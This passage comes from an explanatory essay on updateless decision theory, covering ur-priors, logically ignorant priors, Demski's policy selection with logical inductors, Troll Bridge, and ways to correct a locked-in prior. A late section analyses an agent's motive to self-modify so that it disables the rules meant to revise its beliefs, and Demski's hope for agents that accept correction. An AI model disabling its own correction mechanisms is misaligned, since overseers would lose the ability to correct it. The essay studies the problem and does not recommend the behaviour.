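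The agent also has to find out which ur-prior is the rational one. Meacham points out that believers in uniqueness don't identify it by saying that there is exactly one. Until someone describes the function in detail, an agent can only estimate it. It could do this by averaging over candidate ur-priors, just as a variant of cohesive decision theory in Meacham's 2010 paper averages over what the agent now thinks its initial credences might have been.

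Suppose an agent thinks the rational weight for Lizard World is equally likely to be 0.001 or one in a billion. The policy of giving up $100 for the lizards is worth $900.10 at the first weight and about −$100 at the second, an average of about $400, so the agent still makes the sacrifice. It would stop only if it became at least 90 per cent confident in the smaller weight. Further reflection on which hypotheses are plausible might make it that confident, whereas an agent with a fixed weight of 0.001 would always make the sacrifice. Observing that it lives on Earth would not make it that confident, since this has no obvious bearing on what someone without evidence should believe.

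Carr (2019) argues in *A modesty proposal* that accuracy-first epistemology has serious difficulty allowing for uncertainty about which priors are rational. Accuracy-first epistemology tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accurate beliefs.

Even agents that knew the one rational ur-prior could conflict. Meacham sketches a global version of his rule, in which an agent uses a shared ur-prior to choose a strategy for every possible agent, then carries out its own part. If two drivers in a game of Chicken each choose by their own utilities, each selects the arrangement in which it goes straight and the other swerves. Both therefore go straight and get −10. They agree about all the probabilities, but each assumed that the other would swerve.

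### If several are permissible

Many philosophers reject uniqueness and hold that people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree, a position called permissivism. In the machine example, one person might give the simpler theory a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and neither would be making a mistake. If both are updateless, one commits to paying Omega and the other to refusing.

Permissivism is less of a problem for updating agents, because the differences between their priors usually matter less and less as they share evidence. The updateless agents may keep their opposed policies even if engineers open the machine and prove the simpler theory right, provided that Omega rewards only those who would pay regardless of what the engineers found.

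It is also unclear how to select one permissible ur-prior and keep to it. Meacham considers a rule that replaces a person's flawed credences or standards with the closest rational function, but two rational functions might be equally close. One version of the rule then lets the person switch between them at will, which would allow an updateless agent to pay on Monday and refuse on Tuesday. Another version prevents switching but needs something to break the tie, and Meacham finds it hard to see what that could be. A third requires the person to pick one function and always use it, but doesn't cover anyone who has already failed to do this. If uniqueness is true, the problem doesn't arise, because only one ur-prior is permissible.

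Pettigrew selects priors with a rule from decision theory for choosing when no probabilities are available. The rule scores a credence function by its accuracy in the best case, the next best and so on down to the worst, with a fixed weight for each. The weights express an attitude to risk, so a cautious person and a bold one may end up with different priors. The rule can also permit more than one prior for the same person. Pettigrew then tries using the rule to choose a prior together with a plan for updating it. The permissible priors now depend on what evidence the person might later receive, and in one example two different sets of possible evidence have no permissible prior in common. Pettigrew concludes that one should choose the prior separately. An updateless agent that used such a prior would still carry one attitude to risk into everything it did afterwards.

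### Commitments that nobody was in a position to make

Someone who gave Omega's coin an even chance of heads before the toss had a reason to commit to paying, even if they never made that commitment.

An ur-prior may not represent anyone's beliefs at any time. On the functional reading, it is whatever function fits a person's history. On the standards reading, it describes how plausible a person finds hypotheses when they set their evidence aside, which they may have worked out only in middle age, after learning a great deal. Nobody ever held an ur-prior as their actual beliefs before a coin toss, when they could have gained from making a promise.

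A defender of ur-priors could answer that the updateless rule doesn't require an actual promise, so it shouldn't require an actual moment for making one. Meacham's rule is consistent with this, since it requires no plans, willpower or foresight. But the defender then needs another reason for giving the ur-prior authority over action. If evidence makes only one state of belief rational, the ur-prior is at least the right opinion for a person who knows nothing. It doesn't follow that a person who knows they live on Earth should give up $100 because of that opinion.

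## Should the prior be ignorant of logical and mathematical facts?

An ur-prior reflects no evidence about the world, but if it obeys the ordinary laws of probability, it is certain of every mathematical truth. This matters when Omega's game uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, so that Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd and pays out if it is even. If the digit is odd, the ur-prior gives "odd" a probability of 1, so a policy of paying is worth −$100. To value the deal at $450, as with the coin, the agent needs a prior that gives "odd" and "even" equal probability, although one of them is mathematically impossible.

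### Why an agent might need to be ignorant

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency seems to require such a prior. Suppose an AI can't yet compute the digit and has to write a successor that can, which will play Omega's game on its behalf. Only whether the successor pays when asked matters, so the AI is in effect accepting or refusing a bet that wins $1,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that considers even and odd equally likely accepts the bet and writes a successor that pays. If the AI later plays the game itself, after computing the digit, it must also pay, or it will do what it would not have let a successor do.

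The AI then has to keep paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this startling, because the AI accepts bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where arithmetic is different. But someone in the discussion noted that if Omega's "coin" were whether 1 equals 1, the AI would already know the answer when it wrote the successor, and would not take the bet. The argument therefore supports ignorance only of facts that the agent couldn't work out when it would have made the commitment, and someone still has to choose that time.

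### Why the prior is hard to write down

Besides assigning each parity a probability of one half, the prior has to specify what else would be true if the digit were different, including what the agent would do. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to score theories that may be inconsistent. A theory's "quality" is the chance that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency, so a fully consistent theory has a quality of 1. The attempt ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate a statement such as "If this digit of pi were different, the agent would pay."

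Scott Garrabrant hoped that logical inductors would help. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the customer, and that it is hard to apply to mathematics, where an inference can be easy or hard to make, not simply known or unknown. A logical inductor therefore only has to ensure that no trader with a reasonably quick and simple strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices at limited risk. If the inductor kept pricing "the nth digit is even" at 0.8, for instance, a trader could keep making money by selling that claim for one digit after another.

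*Universal Inductors* introduces the universal inductor, a variant of the logical inductor that Garrabrant thought would be especially helpful for building an updateless agent. It resembles a logical inductor that has been given no theorems, and its probabilities form a proper distribution at every stage. Garrabrant tried to use one as the prior for evaluating policies in a two-part agent. A prover lists theorems, and a chooser selects a policy that assigns an action to every list the prover might produce. The chooser scores policies with the universal inductor, which has no information about which list will appear.

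The attempt failed because a powerful universal inductor can predict the late digits of pi without using any theorems about pi. After seeing enough early digits, it assigns high probability to the correct continuation, because a very short program prints all of pi. A program that prints pi with one wrong digit near the trillionth place must also specify that place, which usually takes about 40 more bits. Under a universal prior, this makes the altered sequence about a trillion times less probable. The agent therefore treats paying as an almost certain loss whenever the digit is odd. A universal inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory is true, but Omega's game requires uncertainty about the output of a calculation.

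### Policy selection step by step

Demski's method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gets the required ignorance from a lack of time. Suppose the agent can run a logical inductor for n days before it has to act, and let f(n) be a much smaller number of days. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) days.
2. It considers a set of programs, each of which takes a full list of the inductor's prices and outputs an action. It estimates the expected utility of adopting each program, using the prices on day f(n).
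3. It selects the program with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor until day n, gives that day's prices to the selected program, and takes whatever action the program outputs.

The agent uses its beliefs on day f(n) as the evaluation prior and its beliefs on day n as the observation. Most of the useful programs are short, because the day-n prices already reflect most of the reasoning they need. One program takes the action that looks best by those prices, so an agent running it is an ordinary updating agent. Another pays Omega regardless of what the prices imply about the digit.

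The agent occasionally tries a program at random, so that the inductor can learn what each one leads to. The agent also has to add new programs to the set slowly, because if it compared many programs whose values it had estimated badly, the highest estimate would probably be an overestimate.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose that n is 1,000,000, f(n) is 1,000, and the digit takes 50,000 days to compute. On day 1,000, the inductor assigns a probability of about one half to the digit being even if it has learned that it can't predict such digits. The program that pays is then worth $450, and the program that acts on the inductor's later probabilities is worth nothing because it would refuse to pay. The agent therefore selects the program that pays. By day 1,000,000 the agent may know that the digit is odd, but the selected program still pays.

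The agent only needs to have learned from similar digits that its quick methods predict them no better than chance. It doesn't have to prove that the digit is hard to compute, since finding such a proof could be harder than computing the digit.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Policy selection also helps in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. One box holds $1,000, and the other, which is now closed, may hold $1 million. The predictor can run the inductor only until some day before n, and it puts the $1 million in the closed box if the prices on that day give at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will take only that box.

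By day n, the agent can work out what the predictor did. If it acts on that knowledge, it takes both boxes, since this gets it an extra $1,000 whether or not the closed box is full. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but over a long series of similar games it learns that the agent takes both. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000 because it knew too much when it chose.

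If f(n) is small enough, the predictor can repeat the calculation that selects the agent's program, so it responds to whichever program the agent selects. On day f(n), the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do. It expects the box to be full if its program takes only that box, so it selects such a program and gets $1 million. It could do slightly better with a program that takes both boxes a little less than 5 per cent of the time, which would add nearly $50 on average. If the predictor instead put in an amount proportional to its confidence, the box would contain only about $950,000 for the same program, so the agent would do best to take one box every time.

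### How long should the agent think before it chooses?

The function f determines how early the agent commits. The table compares two agents, again with n = 1,000,000. One agent's f(n) is the square root of n, and the other's is the base-2 logarithm of n, which grows much more slowly. The table assumes that both agents have sensible beliefs when they select a program, and that Omega's digit is odd.

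| | f(n) = √n | f(n) = log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| Day on which the agent selects a program | 1,000 | 20 |
| Omega uses a digit that takes 10 days to compute | Refuses | Refuses |
| Omega uses a digit that takes 500 days to compute | Refuses | Pays |
| Omega uses a digit that takes 50,000 days to compute | Pays | Pays |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs for 400 days | Gets $1,000 | Gets $1 million |
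| Size of n at which the agent thinks for 1,000 days before selecting | 1,000,000 | About 10^301 |

The logarithm covers more cases, but it makes the agent rely on what it believed after only 20 days. If the inductor still priced "even" at 0.05 on that day, the program that pays would look $45 worse than refusing, and the agent would miss the deals that its early choice was meant to secure. It might also select an absurd program that the day-20 prices happened to favour. These prices would improve as n grew, but extremely slowly. Demski considers this a trade-off, because accepting Omega's deal on easier digits means taking crazier possibilities seriously. His theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they do not determine f.

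To get around the problem, one reader suggested that the agent look for games like Omega's at the start and immediately decide how to play them. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognise such games or decide what to do about them. Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could add an earlier stage, using its beliefs on day f(f(n)) to decide how to use those of day f(n). With the square root, the first decision would then come on about day 32. Soto, who had tried something similar with Demski, thought that extra stages would give more protection against harmful knowledge but would also leave more silly decisions to the earliest stage.

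The agent could also select a program that thinks for longer before it settles on a strategy. For this to work, the agent's early beliefs must at least reflect how unreliable they are. But Demski explains in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about the quality of beliefs after a short time. An inductor's beliefs on day 20 may be confidently wrong and give the agent no reason to wait.

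### Handing control to a stronger reasoner

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant explains why ignorance of mathematics is harder to handle than ignorance of a coin toss. In the simple models where updateless agents work well, the agent knows all of logic from the start, and only its observations are new. It is as capable at the beginning as it will ever be, so it can write down what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the instructions without thinking.

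An agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its earliest self can't list the right response to every calculation it might later make, so it has to choose a complicated program and let that program run. It thereby hands control to a more powerful reasoner that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to other problems in which a limited agent directs a stronger one, usually a person directing an AI.

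Demski and colleagues describe a related problem. After a coin toss, the agent has one new fact to respond to. After more thought, all of its beliefs may have changed, so a policy has to respond to its entire belief state. If an inductor assigns probabilities to 1,000 sentences and each probability can take 1,000 values, there are 10^3,000 possible belief states. A sentence that describes even the current state is much longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to, so it has no estimate of how likely that state was.

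Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that follows extra rules for these very long sentences, so that an agent could treat its changes of mind as ordinary observations. Demski and colleagues think this solves the problem of size. They conjecture that an updateless agent could use such an inductor if it met a few more conditions, but they describe their ideas as preliminary.

### What does Omega hold fixed?

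One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that the game with a digit of pi was well defined. If the digit is even, Omega has to determine what the agent would have done after checking the digit and finding that it was odd, but an agent that checks correctly will find that it is even.

A reply in the discussion suggested that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. When the digit is even, Omega can prove both "If the digit is odd, the agent pays" and "If the digit is odd, the agent refuses," because anything follows from a false premise. It could then accept whichever claim has the shorter proof. Another participant objected that there might be a very short proof of the digit itself. The agent might then be unable to make the right claim have the shorter proof, and it is unclear why the agent should lose money for that.

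*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which Diffractor wrote up after a discussion with Demski, raises a more general difficulty. Omega might alter the parts of the agent that calculate the digit and observe what the agent then does, but an inductor can get the digits of pi in many ways, including disguised calculations, random sampling and programs that check themselves for errors. To change the digit everywhere without creating a contradiction, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

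Suppose the digit is really even, and Omega alters only the calculations it can easily find. Alice's calculations are disguised, so she still believes that the digit is even. She expects never to have to pay, so a policy of paying seems free to her, and she pays in Omega's test. Bob's calculations are easy to find, so the altered Bob believes that the digit is odd and refuses. Omega gives Alice $1,000 and Bob nothing, although they had the same beliefs about the real digit. Diffractor considers this unfair because the reward depends on how each agent thinks rather than on what it does. Omega in effect changes the agent's prior and then judges the agent by what the changed version does.

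Diffractor also argues that an agent should learn everything that stays the same in Omega's imagined alternative. Suppose a signal is equally likely to be green or red. Omega's coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time after green and 25 per cent after red. The payment on tails is $100 and the reward on heads is $200 (Diffractor uses $1 and $2). An agent that always pays gets $50 on average. One that agrees to pay only after green gets 0.5 × (0.75 × $200 − 0.25 × $100) = $62.50. As with the practice tosses of a biased coin, this works only if Omega keeps the signal fixed when it imagines the coin landing the other way.

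For pi, this suggests that the agent should use all the mathematics that Omega leaves alone and be ignorant only of what Omega changes. Diffractor's proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors. If the suggestion is right, how ignorant the prior should be depends on the predictor, so no single mathematically ignorant prior will suit every predictor.

Demski had his own doubts by 2019, when he wrote in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that being updateless still seemed wise for empirical facts but didn't seem to make sense for logical ones. He was uncomfortable with this because he didn't think there should be a clean division between the two. He suggested that agents might instead learn to get the right results in cases like Omega's, without relying on a fixed prior. He has not given up on being updateless about calculations, though. He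 and his colleagues want an agent that acts on its calculations unless it has a good reason not to, so that a terrible early prior does less damage.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers wanted agents to use everything they calculate and be updateless only about what they observe, a distinction that Demski found uncomfortable. Such an agent would pay Omega when the game depends on a coin toss, but refuse when it depends on a digit of pi that the agent has computed. The reader accepted that the agent would do badly in a world with many games like the one with pi, but saw no reason to expect many of them. If such games did arise, the agent could bind itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent to play for it.

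Soto replied that calculation and observation have no sharp boundary, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's criticism of the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The reader thought the boundary was clear, because given a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, whatever the agent works out internally counts as calculation. This definition is fairly clear, but it has odd results. An agent that reads the digit in a printed table has made an observation and will pay Omega, while an agent that computes the same digit has not and will refuse.

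The example also shows that the rule can discourage thinking, although the reader had argued it never would. Before the agent knows the digit, it expects to gain $450 by looking it up and nothing by computing it, so it has a reason not to compute it. The agent could avoid this by binding itself first, but only if it thinks to do so in time.

The disagreement matters most in dealings with rivals. In Chicken, two agents that always use their calculations avoid the crash that happens when both drivers trust an early guess, but a rival that commits first can still exploit them. Soto thought bargaining might often involve situations like this, even if nobody ever plays Omega's game with a digit of pi. The reader thought Soto's bargaining examples showed the opposite, since they seemed to be cases where ignoring one's calculations plausibly leads to terrible decisions. Which policy is better depends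 on how many rivals would exploit an agent that thinks first, and neither Soto nor the reader had evidence about that.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection also fails in a problem where no amount of early ignorance seems to help. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results mostly due to Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for not crossing, and −10 if the bridge explodes under it. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as a random experiment or a contradiction in its logic. An agent that crosses because it expects to be safe will be safe.

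An agent that reasons about its own proofs can nevertheless argue itself out of crossing:

1. Suppose I could prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. I would then prefer to stay, so if I crossed anyway, it would be because of a random experiment or a contradiction in my logic.
3. The troll blows up the bridge in both of those cases, so crossing would indeed lead to an explosion.
4. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make the claim true.

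By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "If X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. In a version with probabilities, it doesn't cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, because it has become certain that the explosion would happen.

An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and still stop on the day it finds the proof. Policy selection only postpones that day. Suppose the proof takes 1,000 days to find. If f is the square root, the agent will find the proof before selecting a program once n reaches 1,000,000. If f is the logarithm, this happens once n reaches about 10^301. For any f that keeps growing, the agent eventually finds the proof. If f stopped growing, the agent might never find it, but it would also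 have to select every later program from the same crude beliefs.

The agent can refuse in the digit game because it has learned too much before choosing, whereas the trouble at the bridge comes from how it reasons about an action it might not take. It treats crossing as a sign that its own reasoning is faulty, and concludes that the bridge will explode if it crosses. *Troll Bridge* suggests that agents may need an entirely different account of what would happen if they acted otherwise, or that the problem may be too hard.

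The result is less certain for logical inductors than for agents that trust every proof completely. When Demski first sketched the argument, he had not checked it in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that it worked. *Passing Troll Bridge*, by Diffractor, found that an inductor that prices a statement at 100 per cent as soon as it proves it probably stops crossing. The standard inductor can apparently fail too, because a proof lets traders bet as much as they like on the explosion without risk, which makes the agent believe in it.

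Diffractor therefore limited how much each trader can bet at once and gave one trader a large budget to keep betting that crossing is safe. If an explosion proof appeared, the agent might not believe it, so step 2 would fail and the agent could go on crossing. Diffractor had not proved one part of the argument. He called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected that a true solution would not use random experiments.

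## What can be done when the early prior was wrong?

The earlier an agent fixes its evaluation prior, the more likely it is to lock in a serious mistake. But before trying to correct the prior, the agent has to establish that it was wrong. Having to pay Omega $100 for nothing doesn't establish this, because an agent that made a sound bet and lost has to pay just as much as one that should never have made the bet.

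### A bad prior or bad luck?

The repeated mugging from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, in which every weekly visit depends on the same coin toss, makes the difference easy to calculate. The agent pays $100 a week after tails, and the reward after heads is $10,000 a week. Suppose the agent values money linearly and has a weekly discount factor of 0.99, so a dollar next week is worth 99 cents today. A dollar a week for ever, starting now, is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = $100. If p is the chance of heads, a policy of always paying is worth

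1,000,000p − 10,000(1 − p)

At even odds, the expected value is $495,000. If the right chance of heads was 0.005, it is −$4,950. The break-even chance of heads is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

Seeing tails does little to show which chance was right. Tails is only about twice as likely when the chance of heads is 0.5 per cent as when it is 50 per cent, and later weeks add no evidence because Omega keeps using the same toss. If Omega tossed the coin again every week, 20 tails in a row would show which chance was right, because a fair coin produces such a run about once in a million attempts, whereas a coin with a 0.5 per cent chance of heads produces one about 90 per cent of the time. With a single toss, the agent needs other evidence, such as a record of the coin's earlier tosses.

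Calling a prior wrong also requires a standard. Demski points out that on a strictly subjective view of probability, no coin is really fair, because each toss lands one way or the other and the odds describe only someone's ignorance. But anyone asking which prior to use is already looking for a standard that some priors meet and others don't. Demski regards a coin as fair if its toss fits naturally into a sequence in which the share of heads settles near one half and he can find no other pattern to exploit. This standard is less helpful for Lizard World, which doesn't belong to any obvious sequence.

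### Why doubt alone is no reason to stop

An agent that has paid Omega for a hundred weeks might think that its prior could have been wrong and that it would be prudent to stop. Suppose it had this doubt from the start and divided its belief between two chances of heads, 0.5 and 0.005. If each gets half the weight, the average chance of heads is about 25 per cent and always paying is worth $245,025. If 0.005 gets 99 per cent of the weight, always paying is still worth $49.50. Refusing is best only if 0.005 gets more than 100/101 of the weight, or about 99.01 per cent.

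Doubt has so little effect because the possible gain is a hundred times the possible loss. Each weekly payment is worth $4,950 if the odds were even and −$49.50 if the chance of heads was 0.005, so the hundredth payment is as good a bet as the first. In general, doubt favours the hypothesis with more at stake, so it can also support sacrifices for the lizards.

An agent that expects to learn more about the coin can include an exception in its policy. Suppose it gives the two possible chances of heads equal weight and will see a reliable record of the coin's earlier tosses. It could commit to paying unless the record shows that heads was very unlikely. If Omega considers only how the agent would respond to the record the agent actually saw, this policy is worth half of $495,000, or $247,500. That is $2,475 more than always paying, and the agent doesn't have to revise its prior.

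A case for revising the prior must therefore explain why the doubt was not already in it.

### Three kinds of mistake

The explanation depends on what went wrong:

- **Missing possibilities.** The agent had not thought of some relevant hypothesis, so it could not give that hypothesis a weight. It might have reserved some weight for "something I haven't thought of", but this would not have told it which policy to adopt.
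- **False mathematics.** The agent made a mistake in a calculation, or had not yet done the calculation. Its early beliefs about mathematics may not even include sensible doubts about themselves.
- **Wrong weights.** The agent considered the right hypotheses but judged their plausibility badly.

Revision is hardest to justify when the prior's weights were wrong. If the agent knew that it was judging in haste, it could have spread its belief more widely, and the calculation above would apply. To justify revising the prior, it needs a reason that was not available to it at the time. For example, it might realise that it gave two hypotheses equal weight only because it had happened to write down two. *Open-minded updatelessness* suggests that agents should plausibly be able to revisit their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors, but leaves the details to future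 work.

An agent that has just seen tails would save money by finding an argument that heads had been unlikely all along. If it would find one whenever it lost, Omega can predict this and will pay it nothing after heads. The agent should therefore ask whether it would have accepted the same argument before the toss, or after heads.

### Letting the evaluation prior lag behind

Demski's Eventual Learning condition lets the agent update its evaluation prior after a delay. Let P_t be the beliefs the agent would have after conditioning on all its observations up to time t. At time t, the agent follows the best policy according to P_f(t), where f(t) is usually much smaller than t but grows without limit. The agent ignores recent observations when it evaluates policies, but every observation eventually enters that prior.

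The table below shows how the choice of f affects an agent that sees Omega's coin land tails in week 10. The values are for that week and compare the agent's policy with never paying. The last column assumes that the agent initially gives Lizard World a weight of 0.001 and makes one observation a week, each twice as likely on Earth as in Lizard World. After four such observations, Lizard World's weight is too low to justify a $100 sacrifice.

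| f(t) | Week the agent stops paying Omega | Value if the odds were even | Value if the chance of heads was 0.005 | Week it starts refusing the lizards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | Never starts | $0 | $0 | 4 |
| t/2 | 20 | about $47,000 | about −$470 | 8 |
| √t | 100 | about $295,000 | about −$2,950 | 16 |
| log₂ t | 1,024 | about $495,000 | about −$4,950 | 16 |

The agent can still accept new deals. With f(t) = √t, its evaluation prior in week 400 includes only the first 20 weeks of observations, so it pays for a coin that Omega tossed in week 399. Demski wants learning to be slow enough that an agent facing a new coin each week learns to pay.

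But the agent eventually abandons good deals as well as bad ones. By stopping in week 100, it gives up about $200,000 if the odds were even, and saves about $2,000 if the chance of heads was 0.005. The agent can't justify that exchange using its original prior. Demski doesn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can refuse to learn.

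A related condition, Learning-UDT, requires the original prior and the updated beliefs to agree in the long run. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to P_n. The repeated mugging makes this impossible, because paying every week is best according to the agent's beliefs from week 9, before it saw the result, while refusing every week is best according to its beliefs from week 10.

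Learning-UDT therefore restricts which priors an agent may have. An updateless agent with a suitable prior would satisfy Learning-UDT without changing that prior, because disagreements about old observations would stop affecting what the agent should do. Demski leaves open whether a prior can meet this condition, be broad enough for the agent to learn what world it is in, and still lead the agent to pay Omega on new coin flips.

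### A slow adviser for a fast reasoner

Eventual Learning concerns observations, but an agent may also need to correct its mathematical beliefs. In policy selection, the agent uses beliefs from a short calculation to decide how it will use the results of a longer one. If the short calculation also gets longer over time, those beliefs can eventually change, and the agent can revise its policy. They change slowly, though, so the original policy may stay in force for a long time.

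Suppose an arithmetic error makes a deal that loses $100 a week look profitable. The fast reasoner finds the error in week 1. The adviser works at a fiftieth of the speed and finds it in week 50, so the agent loses $4,900 before it stops. If the agent had permanently committed to a policy based on the faulty calculation, it would never stop.

The adviser could reduce this loss by telling the fast reasoner to check the arithmetic and act on the result. But in the version of Omega's game that uses a digit of pi, checking the arithmetic also reveals that the agent has lost the bet. The adviser would have to know in advance which calculations will correct its mistakes and which will only reveal the result of a sound bet. An adviser that learns slowly doesn't have to classify the calculations, but the agent then reacts late to its mistakes and eventually also stops paying when it loses the bet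 on the digit.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* favours updating on logical facts but not on physical ones. The commenter believes that a formal condition on the agent's long-run losses would imply something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it. Updating only on logical facts could correct the arithmetical error, but not a mistaken weight for Lizard World.

### Bargaining among hypotheses

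Negotiation among the agent's hypotheses could also limit how much one of them can demand from the others. One standard method, Nash bargaining, selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

In Demski's example, the agent has $500 and Omega visits five times, using the same coin throughout. The heads and tails branches bargain over how many times the agent should pay. Demski assumes that each would have nothing if they failed to agree, so the product of their gains is the product of their final wealth.

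| Number of payments | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Average at even odds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An ordinary updateless agent that values money linearly would pay all five times, because that gives the highest average. The bargaining agent pays twice. Even if Omega kept coming back forever, by the same calculation it would still pay only twice, so it would never lose more than $200. It gets this protection without having to discover whether its prior was wrong.

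If the bargain determines the weights, heads and tails might not get equal weight even when the coin is fair. In this example, an agent that valued money linearly would consider two payments optimal only if it gave heads a weight of exactly 1/101, and at that weight it would be indifferent between all six options.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption that each branch would have nothing without a deal. If the tails branch could refuse and keep its $500, it would agree to pay only as part of a larger bargain. Demski has not worked out such a bargain and calls the analysis "hand-wavy".

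The example may also not need bargaining. Maximising the product of two amounts is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent with even odds and logarithmic utility would also pay twice. Such an agent is cautious about losing most of its money, but it hasn't corrected its prior.

### Choosing a prior that limits the damage

Designers could instead choose an original prior whose mistakes do less harm, for example by limiting the cross-branch stakes it allows. Suppose the agent's prior assumes that Omega's reward can depend on at most the first hundred payments. The agent then pays for a hundred weeks and stops, without revising anything. From then on, its original prior and its updated beliefs lead to the same choices, as Learning-UDT requires. If Omega would have kept bringing rewards forever, the limit costs the agent about $181,000 at even odds.

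Demski concedes that reality may contain no such limit, but he suspects that the limits of the agent's own mind might justify one. The agent has a reason to pay only if it believes that Omega's simulation matches what it would do, and a finite agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once. This limits the number of links between branches but not how much depends on each, so a single link with a $1 million reward could still lead the agent to make sacrifices for the lizards.

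*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests a conservative prior, under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart, but does not construct one. In a simple version, designers might deliberately give a weight of 0.001 to worlds that fine the agent $1 million for any commitment it makes too early. The expected fine would be $1,000, which is enough to keep the agent out of a deal worth $450.

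The same fine would not stop the agent from accepting the repeated mugging, because the expected gain of $495,000 is far larger. Stopping it would take a fine of about $495 million, so designers would have to know roughly how large a deal the agent might be offered or make the fine grow with the deal. They would also have to specify when the agent knows enough for the fines to end, which is the same problem as choosing when it should commit.

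### When a new possibility comes to mind

No choice of weights can help with a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, and conditioning never adds new hypotheses. *Open-minded updatelessness* therefore proposes that an agent construct a new prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent works out what weights it should have given at the start to everything it can now conceive of, then follows the best policy still available under those weights.

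In the essay's game of Chicken, suppose Alice plans to go straight regardless because she has never imagined a "crazy" predictor that always goes straight. When the predictor goes straight, she realises such predictors exist and decides she should have given them a prior weight of 0.3. With the payoffs used earlier, going straight is worth −2.3 under the new prior and giving way is worth −1, so she gives way.

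A normal predictor can exploit this by immediately bringing the new possibility to her attention. She then gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 1. The essay shows that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the best policy under its enlarged prior. It favours the latter, which in this example is still better on average than refusing to reconsider.

Alice also needs a way to choose the new weights. One proposal is to keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' weights the same, so that two with odds of 3:1 stay at 3:1 after she adds a third. Critics point out that the new possibility may be relevant to those odds.

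### Would the agent disable its own revisions?

The critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that any agent that updates has a motive to modify itself. Suppose an agent with f(t) = √t knows in week 9 that Omega is about to toss the coin. It can foresee that if the coin lands tails, it will stop paying in week 100, and that this lowers the value of the deal by about $200,000. It would therefore pay almost that much to disable the rule that updates its evaluation prior. The rule would then do little to remedy lock-in, because the agent would disable it before it took effect.

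Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents lack the motive to self-modify. He added that a rational agent could notice the learning problem in its own design as easily as he could. If so, this motive is not a reason to prefer a fixed prior over one that changes.

Demski and colleagues have since filled part of this gap. They prove one result for agents that choose a whole policy at once, but find it unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision. Their second result is for agents that choose one action at a time. It doesn't require the agent to know what it will do later, but it needs stronger assumptions. For example, each self-modification may change only one later response, and the agent must not underestimate how good its later choices will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what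 it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, claims to weaken the assumption about later choices for agents that learn over time.

These theorems weaken Demski's reply, but they do not show that the agent's prior is good. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent modification was wise, because it never sees all the consequences in finite time. If the agent disables its own revisions in week 9, it relies entirely on the prior that those revisions were meant to correct.

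An open-minded agent may have less reason to do this. According to *Open-minded updatelessness*, such an agent would want to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded takes more computation, might lead to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or changes how others respond to it. Rivals could easily respond differently, since a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate and therefore more effective as a commitment.

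Demski hopes to design agents that have no motive to prevent their own revisions. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he describes open-minded updatelessness as a way to align an agent with an unknown prior, much as ordinary updatelessness aligns it with a known one. An agent that regarded its current prior as only an estimate of the right one could accept a later correction as part of what it was trying to do. It would still have to distinguish corrections from excuses not to pay, and no one has yet proved that such an agent would stay willing to revise.

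## Whose beliefs should an AI system's prior express?

An agent that treats its prior as an estimate must be estimating something. For an AI system that acts on people's behalf, an obvious candidate is what those people believe. Demski arrives at this idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* through a thought experiment in which we have found the right utility function for humans and can build an updateless agent that uses it, but still have to choose its prior.

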